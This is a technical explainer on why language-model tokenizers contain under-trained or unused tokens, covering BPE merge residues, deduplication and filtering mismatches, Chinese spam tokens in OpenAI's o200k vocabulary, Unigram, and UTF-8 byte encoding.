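F₁ is the number of times the tokenizer emits t itself, and F₂ is the number of times it emits longer tokens built from t. For "includ" in the toy example, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 200, so the ratio is 1/201, the same as the emission share. For other tokens, the ratio and the emission share can differ because the ratio doesn't count t when it appears inside a token that wasn't built from it, such as "he" in a "the" built from "th" and "e".

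A low ratio is not enough to identify a residue. The token "perform" occurs mostly inside "performance" and "performing", and "re" and "ing" occur mostly inside longer words, yet all three are sensible units. Sun and colleagues separate such tokens from residues by the variety of their neighbours, which they measure as entropy:

**S_left(t) = −Σₛ p(s, t | t) log p(s, t | t)**

**S_right(t) = −Σₛ p(t, s | t) log p(t, s | t)**

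**S(t) = min{S_left(t), S_right(t)}**

Here p(s, t | t) is the fraction of t's occurrences in which token s comes directly before it, and p(t, s | t) is the fraction in which s comes directly after it. Entropy is zero if the neighbour is always the same and rises as the neighbours become more numerous and more evenly spread. A score of 4 corresponds to 16 equally common neighbours if the logarithms are base 2, or about 55 if they are natural.

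Taking the smaller of the two values matters for a fragment such as " includ", which can follow almost any word but has only a few possible continuations. A prefix such as "re", by contrast, has many possible neighbours on both sides. A token counts as a residue only if both its ratio and its entropy score are at or below chosen limits.

A token that occurs n times in the text used for counting has at most n different neighbours on either side, so its entropy cannot exceed log n. The entropy test therefore cannot protect a legitimate affix or word that is extremely rare in that text.

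### How common are residues?

Sun and colleagues applied the criteria to the English-alphabet entries of six tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Entries examined | Low ratio | Low ratio and low entropy | Limits for ratio and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 107,963 | 5.97% | 4.07% | 0.25 and 4.0 |
| Qwen | 94,376 | 7.65% | 5.07% | 0.25 and 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 9.74% | 6.48% | 0.25 and 4.0 |
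| GPT (o200k) | 128,856 | 13.46% | 8.02% | 0.05 and 3.5 |
| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 12.98% | 8.12% | 0.05 and 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15.63% | 10.36% | 0.05 and 3.5 |

The last three tokenizers have different limits because of how they apply merges. A standard BPE tokenizer stores the exact pair behind each token, so it can build "abcd" only from "ab" and "cd". Tokenizers in the style of OpenAI's tiktoken library store only the finished tokens and their order, so they can also build "abcd" from "a" and "bcd". A token can then come from several pairs, which changes how the ratios are distributed. Because the two groups were measured against different limits, the higher percentages for the last three do not show that those tokenizers are worse.

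The limits within each group are also partly a matter of choice. Sun and colleagues tried several and kept values at which removing the selected tokens barely affected a model's score on a question-answering test or the length of the encoded text. The model can therefore do without those tokens, but it may still have learned them well.

The number of residues also depends on which text researchers count. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Sun and colleagues counted tokens in C4, a public collection of English web pages. A fragment that is rare in C4 may be common in source code. When they repeated the count on program code, the number of residues fell by roughly a sixth in both the Qwen and the GPT tokenizer.

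### Vocabulary size

In the toy example, "includ" is the most used token after five merges but useless after nine. A larger vocabulary lets BPE complete more words and absorb their fragments, and the last tokens it adds come from increasingly rare pairs. Shao found that the share of residues generally rose with vocabulary size, though not at every step.

*MUTANT* compared two tokenizers of similar size, built from the same text, that shared the first 90% of their entries. For the remaining 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE merges and the other allowed tokens to span several words. Models trained with the ordinary BPE tokenizer had many more tokens whose embeddings were close to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. This suggests that developers can reduce under-training by choosing different entries for the same text, although the experiment examined only embeddings and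 did not use prompts to confirm that the models fail on those tokens.

Vocabulary size alone is a poor predictor of how many under-trained tokens a model has. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B and 75 in Command R+, although both vocabularies hold about 255,000 entries. Gemma 7B had only 800, although it uses the same tokenizer as Gemma 2B. Apart from vocabulary size, Land and Bartolo consider the most important factor to be how closely the tokenizer's training text matches the model's.

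### Splitting rules

Before BPE merges anything, most tokenizers split the text into chunks, typically a word and the space before it. This step is called pre-tokenization. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so the splitting rule determines which strings can become tokens and in which contexts the tokenizer can later produce them.

OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, lets a chunk start with a space or one of many punctuation characters. As a result, its vocabulary contains "$PostalCodesNL", a programming variable with its dollar sign attached. If a space comes before the dollar sign, the tokenizer cannot produce the full token, because the splitting rule puts the space and dollar sign in one chunk and "PostalCodesNL" in another. Land and Bartolo suggest that this sensitivity, combined with the token's very specific content, left such tokens severely under-trained in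 several models. The string is already rare, and the splitting rule also lowers the share of its occurrences that the tokenizer encodes as the full token.

A developer can also create unused tokens by changing the rule that splits text before BPE while keeping the vocabulary. Stability AI's StableLM 2 uses a modified cl100k tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits. The vocabulary still contains the original multi-digit tokens, but BPE can no longer produce them because the new rule separates the digits first.

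Errors in preparing the tokenizer's training text can also create rarely used tokens. The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a model focused on English and Chinese, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that the training text had badly processed line breaks. Programmers often write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so a stray "n" could have been attached to the next word.

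### Entries that the tokenizer never produces

Developers add some tokens by hand after BPE training, for example to mark chat turns or represent characters they consider important. These include more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens in Command R, all clearly untrained according to their embeddings.

The Gemma and Yi tokenizers had a similar problem with hand-added tokens for HTML tags. Pre-tokenization split each tag into pieces before the tokenizer could match it to a single token. Google released a fix for Gemma after Land and Bartolo reported the error. Making such a fix after model training is risky because the tokenizer may begin to produce tokens that the model has never seen.

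An unreachable token can still have been trained. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, in which more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks are unreachable because hand-added tokens for runs of spaces take precedence. Yet the embeddings and the training data indicate that many of these tokens occurred in training. Land and Bartolo traced the discrepancy partly to an incompatible change in a new version of the tokenizer software. The reachability test uses the current tokenizer, but how often a token occurred in training depends on the software the developers used to prepare the data.

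### Would a different algorithm avoid the problem?

The main alternative to BPE, called Unigram, starts with too many tokens and removes the excess. *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (Land and Pinter, 2025) describes the procedure. The program first collects frequent strings, by default ten times the intended vocabulary size in the paper's version, and estimates a probability for each. For each token, it then calculates how much less probable the training text would become if the next best combination of other tokens replaced that token. It discards the tokens whose removal lowers the text's probability least, estimates the probabilities again and repeats the process.

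A Unigram tokenizer has no merge history to replay. To encode a word, it compares the possible splits and picks the one with the highest probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

**P(x₁, …, xₖ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₖ)**

Unigram's initial vocabulary could contain the fragment "includ". If it also contains "include", "includes" and "including", the best split of a word will hardly ever use the fragment, so removing it barely lowers the likelihood of the training text. Bostrom and Durrett compared 20,000-token vocabularies for English Wikipedia and found about 1,500 more very rare tokens with BPE than with Unigram. They concluded that Unigram does not produce junk tokens.

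Unigram training can also create tokens that text rarely uses, though it created fewer than BPE in one comparison. *MinGram* (Land, 2026) trained several English tokenizers, each with 32,768 learned tokens, on one collection of web text. It then counted how often their tokens occurred in a second collection, which it also used to train small language models. With BPE, 172 tokens occurred less than once per ten million tokens of text, compared with 24 for standard Unigram. Most of BPE's rarest tokens were cut-off words, such as " lawsu" with 17 occurrences and " cryptocur" with 44. Unigram's four rarest tokens, including the ordinary English word " sees", never occurred.

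A Unigram tokenizer chooses the split whose token probabilities have the highest product, which can exclude a token entirely. Suppose " see" has a probability of 0.001, "s" has 0.02 and " sees" has 0.00001. Splitting " sees" into " see" and "s" gives 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, twice the probability of the single token, so the tokenizer never emits " sees". Pruning normally removes a token if splitting it gives a higher probability. But the final pruning step discards the least probable tokens without considering how they interact, and Land attributes the unused entries to a last-minute change in how the tokenizer splits such words. A Unigram token can therefore also have an emission share of zero, for reasons unrelated to merges.

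Other rare entries in the Unigram vocabulary include "ClickFunnels", a marketing product, and " propecia", a medicine. Both words seem to have been common in the tokenizer's training text but scarce in the model's, a mismatch that no tokenizer algorithm can entirely prevent.

Land also tested a Unigram tokenizer whose initial strings came from a BPE vocabulary. It had 26 rare tokens, nearly as few as standard Unigram, so the pruning seems to matter more than the initial strings. A version with a simpler pruning rule had 98, which shows that avoiding BPE's merge rules does not guarantee few rare tokens.

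These results concern how often tokens appear, which is only a proxy for whether a model can use them. Land and Bartolo surveyed only BPE models and left Unigram for future work. Chizhov and colleagues compared Unigram with BPE on text compression and token quality, but did not look for under-trained tokens. The evidence that Unigram creates fewer rare tokens than BPE is therefore stronger than any evidence that it leads to fewer failures.

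### When does a merge residue do harm?

A leftover fragment takes up parameters even if it never appears in tokenized text. Sun and colleagues estimate that if 10% of a vocabulary is useless, it wastes 2.6% of the parameters in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.5% in one with 32 billion. But the fragment can cause wrong answers only if some input makes the tokenizer produce it.

Misspellings can make these rare tokens appear. With an extra "s", "assembly" becomes "asssembly", which the tokenizer may split into "ass" and the residue "sembly". Punctuation can do the same in correctly spelled text. In ".assembly", the full stop can attach to the first two letters, leaving ".as" and "sembly". Text that stops in the middle of a word may also produce rare tokens. If a programmer asks for a completion after typing "includ", the natural next letter is "e", but the model has had little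 chance to learn this because the tokenizer normally merges "includ" and "e" into one token.

A model may handle a whole word correctly but fail on a fragment that its tokenizer uses to build the token for that word. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, passes their tests on "Infrastructure" but fails on the fragment "rastructure".

To measure the effect on ordinary tasks, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and altered a word in each so that the tokenizer produced a residue. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points out of 100 and Qwen3-32B's by 0.98. Some of this loss comes from the misspellings themselves. When the researchers removed the residues from the tokenizer but kept the altered questions, the scores rose by only 0.50 and 0.18 points. The residues therefore do little harm on average, even in questions designed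 to trigger them, although they may still cause a few severe failures.

Clean text also contains residues. Using the Qwen tokenizer, Sun and colleagues found at least one in 17% of the items in SQuAD, a reading test, and in 81% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each residue may be uncommon, but the tokenizer has nearly 5,000 of them. Qwen3-8B still answers about 94% of the GSM8K problems correctly.

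This is partly because the definition of a residue limits a token's share of its string's occurrences to 0.25, but doesn't limit how many times the token occurs. If a string occurs ten million times in training and the tokenizer emits the token in 1% of those cases, the token still appears 100,000 times in the training data.

GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, the Pile, so it can be used to check how many residues end up severely under-trained. Sun and colleagues classify 4,342 (9.1%) of the tokenizer's English-alphabet entries as residues. Yet when Land and Bartolo tested the 993 most suspicious tokens in the 20-billion-parameter model, they confirmed only ten as under-trained. In Pythia 6.7B, which uses the same tokenizer, they confirmed 14. Their examples for both models are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", fragments of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer"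 and "affidavit".

These examples support the tokenizer explanation, since the fragments remain under-trained even when the two datasets match. But even if every confirmed token is a residue, fewer than one residue in 300 fails the strict test in either model. A milder test would probably find more failures. The 4–10% figure from Sun and colleagues is therefore an estimate of how much of a vocabulary serves mainly to form longer tokens, and it is a poor guide to how much the model has failed to learn.

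## How do filtering, deduplication and tokenizer reuse leave tokens without training text?

BPE adds a string to the vocabulary only if the string is frequent in the tokenizer's text sample. If the model's training text resembles that sample, the string should be frequent there too. For example, if every learned string occurs at least 1,000 times in a 10-gigabyte sample, each should occur at least about a million times in 10 terabytes of similar text. So if a token rarely appears in the training text, and it is not just a fragment of longer tokens, the training text must differ from the tokenizer's sample.

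Few tokens should lack training text when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data. The Pythia models are a useful test because they and their tokenizer were both trained on the Pile. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 50,063 of the 50,277 vocabulary entries occur at least once in Pythia's training text, which contains about 300 billion tokens.

For many other models, the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. Developers may filter the model's training text, remove duplicates from it, reuse a vocabulary built on other text, or process characters differently for the model than for the tokenizer.

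### Usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary

" SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are usernames of Reddit users who posted in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together. Both names appeared in a table of the forum's most prolific members. Three other names in the table also became tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, one of them shortened from "davidjl123" to "davidjl".

Other odd tokens in the same vocabulary have similarly narrow origins. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the source code of shopping pages, "ForgeModLoader" from logs of the game Minecraft, and " Leilan" from a character in a Japanese mobile game. Several tokens consist only of "ÃÂ" repeated, probably because of text-encoding errors. The 64-character version occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, the public recreation of GPT-2's training data, always on pages from archive.org.

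These strings were frequent on a few websites and rare everywhere else. A filter that drops the forum or shop where a string is concentrated therefore removes nearly all the text containing it, whereas an everyday word would still appear in plenty of text without any one website. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected this kind of filtering in 2023.

The evidence that filtering left GPT-2 tokens without training text is mixed. Many of the odd tokens are missing from a large part of OpenWebText, but the "ÃÂ" strings appear there thousands of times, and GPT-3 still could not repeat shorter strings of this kind. A model can learn little about a frequent token if the token always appears in long runs of the same symbols. The most famous example is also doubtful, since Land and Bartolo did not find " SolidGoldMagikarp" among the under-trained tokens of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's filtering may therefore have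 left enough text for GPT-2 to learn the name.

### Chinese spam in OpenAI's newer vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, called o200k, with GPT-4o in May 2024. Within days, MIT Technology Review reported that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornography websites. According to Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, which quotes the article at length, more than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam sites. Experts told the magazine that poor data cleaning was the likely cause, and OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

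In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label every o200k token with more than two Chinese characters. The panel classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly with gambling or pornography. The paper's two versions put the share of these two categories alone at over 40% and over 23%, so the exact figure is uncertain. By the same definition, polluted tokens make up 1% of the long Chinese tokens in Alibaba's Qwen vocabulary and 0.17% in DeepSeek-V3's. The vocabulary of GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor, has none.

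One reason for the spam may be that outsiders can copy only some Chinese websites. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that large companies in mainland China hold most of the valuable text there and block automated collection. Gambling and adult sites hosted elsewhere are open to anyone, so they make up a larger share of the Chinese text that a foreign developer can gather than of the Chinese text that people read.

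Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain and to repeat both polluted and normal Chinese tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Explains normal | Explains polluted | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
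| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits each polluted phrase into several shorter tokens, and it repeats every phrase. The other three models use o200k and fail to repeat about half of the phrases or more.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap within one model. They asked GPT-4o to write a sentence with each of 166 Chinese tokens, which were two to eleven characters long and not all spam. The sentence contained the whole phrase 45% of the time, compared with 84% when they first split the phrase into separate words. GPT-4o could therefore use most of the words but had trouble with the long tokens.

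### Did OpenAI remove the spam before training the model?

One possible explanation for these failures is that OpenAI built the tokenizer on uncleaned web text and then cleaned the text before training the model. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the spam remained in the pre-training text, the documents from which a model first learns, and was missing only from the later training data that teaches it to answer users.

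Their main evidence is that the models often respond to one polluted phrase with another, an association they could hardly have learned without being trained on the tokens. In mC4, a public collection of web text, they also found a Chinese news page with mostly normal content but spam at the top and bottom, where one gambling phrase appears 67 times. A filter that judges whole pages might well keep it.

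Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam OpenAI used. BPE adds frequent strings first, so a token's number in the vocabulary is a rough guide to its frequency. They fitted this relationship on public datasets, applied it to token 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that pages related to the name made up about 0.5% of the Chinese text. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its place in o200k. But a token's number depends only on the text used to build the tokenizer, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-4o learned from, though Zhang and colleagues present it as an estimate of the model's training data.

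OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, offer more direct evidence because they use almost the same vocabulary and their weights are public. About 936 of their embeddings have a length near 2, while the longest exceed 200. The short ones belong to reserved tokens, some single bytes and one strange byte sequence. None belongs to a Chinese spam token, and many of the spam tokens have unusually long embeddings. If weight decay shrank the embeddings of all tokens absent from the training data, the spam tokens must have appeared in it.

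However, the length of a token's embedding depends on other things besides the token's frequency, such as the developer's training settings and which tokens the last stages of training used most. Among English tokens, some of the longest embeddings belong to " code", "Moreover" and " accordingly", which are typical of programming and step-by-step reasoning. Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one of them.

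A long embedding in gpt-oss is not a sign that the model can read the token. One test took the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and had five OpenAI models translate each token and name its language, four times per token. Of the 49 tokens with published results, GPT-5 was right every time on 18 and wrong every time on 19. The larger gpt-oss model was wrong every time on 26. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, made no errors.

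Even some wrong answers suggest that a model had a little training on the token. When GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a single token in o200k, it gave a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The models also tended to do better on Chinese phrases that appear more often on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.448). GitHub hosts some spam, as well as lists of phrases for content filters to block, so a developer could exclude every gambling website and still leave a few copies of their slogans in the GitHub data. The correlation could also arise because phrases that are more common on GitHub are more common everywhere.

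The evidence therefore suggests that many of the spam tokens had some training text, but too little or the wrong kind. Only OpenAI can say at which stage the rest of the text disappeared.

### How deduplication can empty a token

Developers also remove repeated text, a step called deduplication, so that the model spends more of its training on new material. They have several methods, which catch different kinds of repetition.

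Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. A single changed character is enough to defeat it. Near-duplicate removal compares the short word sequences that two documents contain:

**similarity = sequences in both documents / distinct sequences in either**

If two pages have 100 sequences each and share 90, there are 110 distinct sequences and the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.8, a developer would remove one of the pages. Neither method detects repetition within a document. To remove it, a developer can search for long passages that occur more than once anywhere in the dataset and keep a single copy of each.

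Suppose the last merge in a tokenizer's training joins a pair that occurs 5,000 times. One file in the sample repeats the made-up string "Qzvmarker" 20,000 times. Every pair of neighbouring letters in the string occurs at least that often, so BPE keeps merging until the whole string is one token. This takes up to eight merges, each of which adds an entry to the vocabulary. The developer then prepares the model's training text, which includes the same file:

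| Treatment of the file | String count | Emission share | Training count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 |
| Keep one copy of the repeated string | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Remove the file | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

The tokenizer works as intended in every row, and only the string count changes. Even the 20,000 occurrences in the first row give the model less to learn from than the count suggests. If the model reads 4,096 tokens at a time, they fill only five sequences, in which the token mostly follows itself.

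The number of copies of a string that deduplication removes depends on where they appear. If 20,000 identical pages each contained the string once, exact deduplication would leave one copy. If the pages differed only in their dates, near-duplicate removal would be needed. If 20,000 unrelated pages shared a footer containing the string, both methods would keep every page, and only a search for repeated passages would remove the extra copies. The same search would be needed for a single file that repeats the string.

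*SuperBPE* (2025) trained tokenizers whose tokens can span several words, using a 10-gigabyte sample of the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. One document contained the same academic paper 2,224 times in a row. Long, repetitive documents like this one led to tokens such as " chunk-based processing". Shortening the longest 1% of documents did not remove tokens made of standard phrases that appear on many pages, such as "You are commenting using your".

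These cases show that repeated text can create tokens, but it is an inference that deduplication then leaves those tokens under-trained. A direct test would be to train two models with the same tokenizer, one on the original text and one on the deduplicated text, and count the under-trained tokens in each. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) leaves the effect of deduplication on token frequencies to future work, but argues that deduplicated text should have a more even distribution of bytes, which might seem to favour rare tokens. Both effects are possible at once, because most rare tokens could gain a slightly larger share of the text while the few that exist only because of duplicates lose nearly all of theirs.

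### Single files in StarCoder2

The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published its tokenizer's training text, so Land and Bartolo could trace several under-trained tokens to their sources. One file repeats a variable name made of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" to show how long Java variable names can be. Another contains text in base 64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, and produced the token "BjKPZFq". A third lists solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, and produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German.

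The placeholder token would be nearly useless even for encoding other placeholder text. *From Where Words Come* points out that the file misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so the token matches no correctly spelled copy. BPE also kept the intermediate pieces from which it built the long name, so the same fault in the data produced several more tokens, many of which show signs of under-training too.

Among the 2% of StarCoder2's vocabulary with the most suspicious embeddings, 44% of tokens are whole or partial names of variables and functions. In Qwen 2.5 Coder, which has a much larger vocabulary, such names account for only 0.1%, and 93% are words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

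Nobody has shown that the StarCoder2 developers removed these three files from the model's training text. Sampling can have the same effect even if they didn't. In a separate experiment, *From Where Words Come* trained a small model on a large code collection and a tokenizer on a random 0.25% of that collection. If a name occurs 1,000 times in one sampled file and nowhere else, BPE treats it as if it occurred about 400,000 times in the whole collection.

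Such tokens appeared early in the experiment. The first 5,000 of about 32,500 merges included "PHPFHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants", which occur in only one project, and "chordie", from a collection of guitar tools. Most merges found in unusually few projects produced tokens that showed signs of under-training. The number of projects containing a string predicted these signs better than the number of programming languages containing it. These results rest on embeddings in a model with 100 million parameters, but they support the idea that a string's total count doesn't show how narrowly it is spread.

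### Would it help to deduplicate both texts?

If the developer in the "Qzvmarker" example had removed repeated passages before training the tokenizer, the string would have occurred once in the sample and would not have become a token. Deduplicating both texts with the same method should therefore prevent tokens that exist only because of duplicates. *SuperBPE* recommends paying particular attention to deduplication when training tokenizers, but does not measure how much this reduces under-training.

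The two deduplication methods that compare whole documents would have kept all 2,224 copies in the academic paper, because the copies were in a single document. Deduplication also doesn't solve the sampling problem, because a name that one author uses 1,000 times in different lines of code isn't a duplicated passage. It would not remove merge residues such as " includ" either.

### Borrowed vocabularies

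A developer who reuses a tokenizer also inherits a vocabulary built from someone else's text. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 inherited the Reddit usernames by reusing the GPT-2 tokenizer. Land and Bartolo attribute these models' larger number of under-trained tokens to training text that differs more from the text behind that tokenizer. The new text may never have included the forum the usernames came from, in which case nobody needed to filter them out.

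A tokenizer that suited its first model can also leave tokens under-trained when it is reused with different training text. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer fits the Pile well, but OLMo uses it with different text and has many more under-trained tokens, including a wide range of punctuation sequences.

Some developers extend an existing vocabulary. Qwen and Meta's Llama 3 both start from cl100k, the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4, and add tens of thousands of entries, mainly for other languages in Qwen's case. Both keep odd entries from cl100k, such as "$PostalCodesNL", and introduce new ones. Qwen's include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are correctly formed but never occur in normal text. These entries can't have been chosen for their frequency, so they probably came from a list of characters.

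A model derived from another inherits its poorly trained embeddings along with its vocabulary, so under-trained tokens can reveal where a model came from. A leak had suggested that Mistral derived its "medium" model from Llama 2. Land and Bartolo found that the model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits the leak.

### Line endings and other processing differences

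The tokenizer's training text and the model's training text can contain the same documents but differ in their characters. Windows programs end a line with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed, while most other systems use only the line feed. A tokenizer trained on unprocessed Windows files might create a single token for a closing bracket, a semicolon and a carriage return. If the developer then converts all line endings in the model's training text to line feeds, the bracket and semicolon still occur millions of times, but the token never does. The token can still appear in the model's input when a user pastes in a Windows file.

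This may have happened at Mistral, whose vocabulary contains many punctuation sequences that end in a carriage return. These sequences are the main source of under-trained tokens in its open models. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line feed appears untrained. These include the tab, which is common in tables and source code, so the original documents probably contained these characters. Land and Bartolo suspect that OpenAI normalised the training text but does not normalise users' input in the same way.

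A bug that affects the tokenizer's training text can leave tokens without training text for the model, just as cleaning the model's text can. In Cohere's Command R models, several odd tokens consist of part of the English flag emoji followed by invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced them to an open-source program for reading Wikipedia that converted pictures of flags into emojis. The stray "n" at the start of Yi's "nConsequently" probably has a similar origin. A quality filter would not flag the documents in any of these cases.

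### Oversight or design?

Many of these tokens are easy to spot, and developers may leave them in only because nobody looked at the vocabulary. Some facts support this. The maintainers of the Wikipedia program released a fix after Land and Bartolo sent them one, and Google corrected its handling of HTML tags once it learned of the problem. GPT-4's vocabulary has no polluted tokens, which also suggests that OpenAI included them in the later o200k vocabulary by accident.

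OpenAI still used o200k for GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year after the press had reported the spam tokens, so oversight cannot fully explain why they stayed. Keeping a vocabulary lets existing software and processed training text continue to work, and most users never type the gambling slogans among its tokens.

A more charitable reading is that the tokens are useful because they isolate spam. If the phrase "win the lottery every day" has no token of its own, the model sees it as ordinary words, and thousands of spam pages influence what it learns about "lottery" and "every day". If the phrase has its own token, much of that influence falls on a single embedding. The model can learn to ignore that token and still learn from the rest of the page.

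A few informal trials with GPT-2 fit this idea. With a run of "ÃÂ" inserted into "Paris is the capital of", the model still wrote about France in one of two attempts, about as well as it did without the insertion. A fragment of a username linked to cryptocurrency had more effect, leading GPT-2 to write about digital money in two of three attempts.

But a model would also ignore a token it had never learned, so these trials cannot show that isolation works or that anybody planned it. The plan would also make little sense if the developer had already removed the spam from the training text. If the spam is still there, a developer who can recognise it well enough to give it special tokens could delete it instead. No developer is known to have described such a design. The tokens probably got into the tokenizer by accident and remain because leaving them there is convenient.

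## Does encoding text as bytes remove the problem?

Encoding text as bytes lets a model accept any text, but it doesn't ensure that the model has learned every token it receives. Most of the tokenizers described so far already work on bytes, and models that use them still fail on rare tokens. Some newer models have no vocabulary of word pieces, so they have no merged tokens whose embeddings could go untrained, but they still learn little about words and scripts that rarely appear in their training text.

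### How UTF-8 stores a character

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write them as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and the UTF-8 encoding turns that number into one to four bytes. English letters take one byte each, Cyrillic letters two, most Chinese characters three and most emoji four.

The Chinese character 能 ("to be able") has the number 33,021, or 1000000011111101 in binary. UTF-8 splits these 16 digits into three groups and puts a fixed marker in front of each:

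| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1110 | 10 | 10 |
| Digits of the number | 1000 | 000011 | 111101 |
| Complete byte | 11101000 | 10000011 | 10111101 |
| In hexadecimal | E8 | 83 | BD |

The marker 1110 means a three-byte character starts here, and 10 means the byte continues a character. The last byte has six free digits, so 64 different characters begin with E8 83. A program that receives only those two bytes cannot tell which character the writer meant.

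Unicode contains about 155,000 characters. A vocabulary with one token per character would be larger than the entire vocabularies of many language models and would still contain no words. With bytes, 256 tokens are enough to spell any text.

### Three ways to use bytes

Tokenizers with byte fallback build their vocabulary from whole characters and add a token for each byte value, which they use only for characters without a token of their own. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) gives the example of an Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed" that contains ꙮ, a letter known from a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Gemma 3's tokenizer encodes this letter as the bytes EA, 99 and AE, and the rest of the word with ordinary tokens. The model therefore learns to use byte tokens only from characters missing from the rest of the vocabulary.

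Byte-level BPE starts from single bytes and merges them regardless of character boundaries. Byte models, such as the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), H-Net and Bolmo, take bytes as input and have no fixed vocabulary of longer tokens.

| Design | Examples | Units that may lack training |
|---|---|---|
| Byte fallback | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma | Rare longer tokens, and many byte tokens |
| Byte-level BPE | OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo | Rare longer tokens, including pieces of characters |
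| Byte model | BLT, H-Net, Bolmo | Only byte values that the training text lacks |

All three designs can encode any text if the vocabulary contains every byte. Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that compares byte fallback with byte-level BPE in otherwise identical models, so it is unclear which leads to fewer failures.

### Unused, redundant and missing bytes

Thirteen of the 256 byte values never appear in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 could only begin two-byte versions of characters that already fit into one byte, and F5 to FF could only begin characters beyond the end of Unicode's range. Many tokenizers include these bytes anyway, but ordinary text cannot train them. F1 and F2 are almost as rare. They begin only characters that Unicode has not yet assigned, though Land and Bartolo note that such characters appear on web pages.

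Byte fallback also creates duplicate tokens. The letter A is the single byte 41, so a vocabulary may contain one token for the letter and another for the byte. The tokenizer always uses the letter's token, so the byte token is unreachable. Land and Bartolo found many such duplicates in the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. If all 128 ASCII characters have their own tokens, 141 of the 256 byte tokens never occur in properly encoded text, because 128 are duplicates and 13 represent bytes that UTF-8 does not use. The token for byte 41 has a very high string count but an emission share of zero, while the token for FF, one of the unused bytes, has a string count of zero.

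These surplus tokens rarely matter because ordinary input cannot produce them, but a missing byte token can do more harm. StarCoder2's vocabulary has no token for the byte F1, so the tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. A single unassigned character in a file could therefore make the model treat the text after it as a new document.

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, describes a larger gap in three tokenizers that Meister trained only on English text. The training program created byte tokens only for the values in its sample, so each vocabulary had 224 of the 256. Thirteen of the 32 missing bytes never occur in valid text, but the other 19 can, including the opening brace, {, which is common in program code. The tokenizers delete missing bytes without warning, so a model would receive "if (x) {" as "if (x) ".

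The deletions made the models look better. Meister measured how many bits per byte each model needed to predict program code, where a lower number is better. One configuration scored 0.371 with the incomplete vocabulary and 0.399 with all 256 bytes, so a developer who looked only at this score would have chosen the broken tokenizer. The complete version had to predict carriage returns, which occurred in 3.2% of the sampled test documents but in none of the 10,001 training documents that Meister sampled. The incomplete version deleted them, so they didn't count against its score.

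### Tokens that hold part of a character

Byte-level BPE produces tokens containing incomplete UTF-8 characters because it merges bytes that often occur together. For example, 64 characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Sanskrit, begin with the bytes E0 A4, so BPE is likely to merge this pair early. The Rigveda, a collection of Sanskrit hymns, opens with अग्निमीळे, which has nine Unicode characters. OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer splits it into 12 tokens, one of which contains a complete sign and the first two bytes of the next letter.

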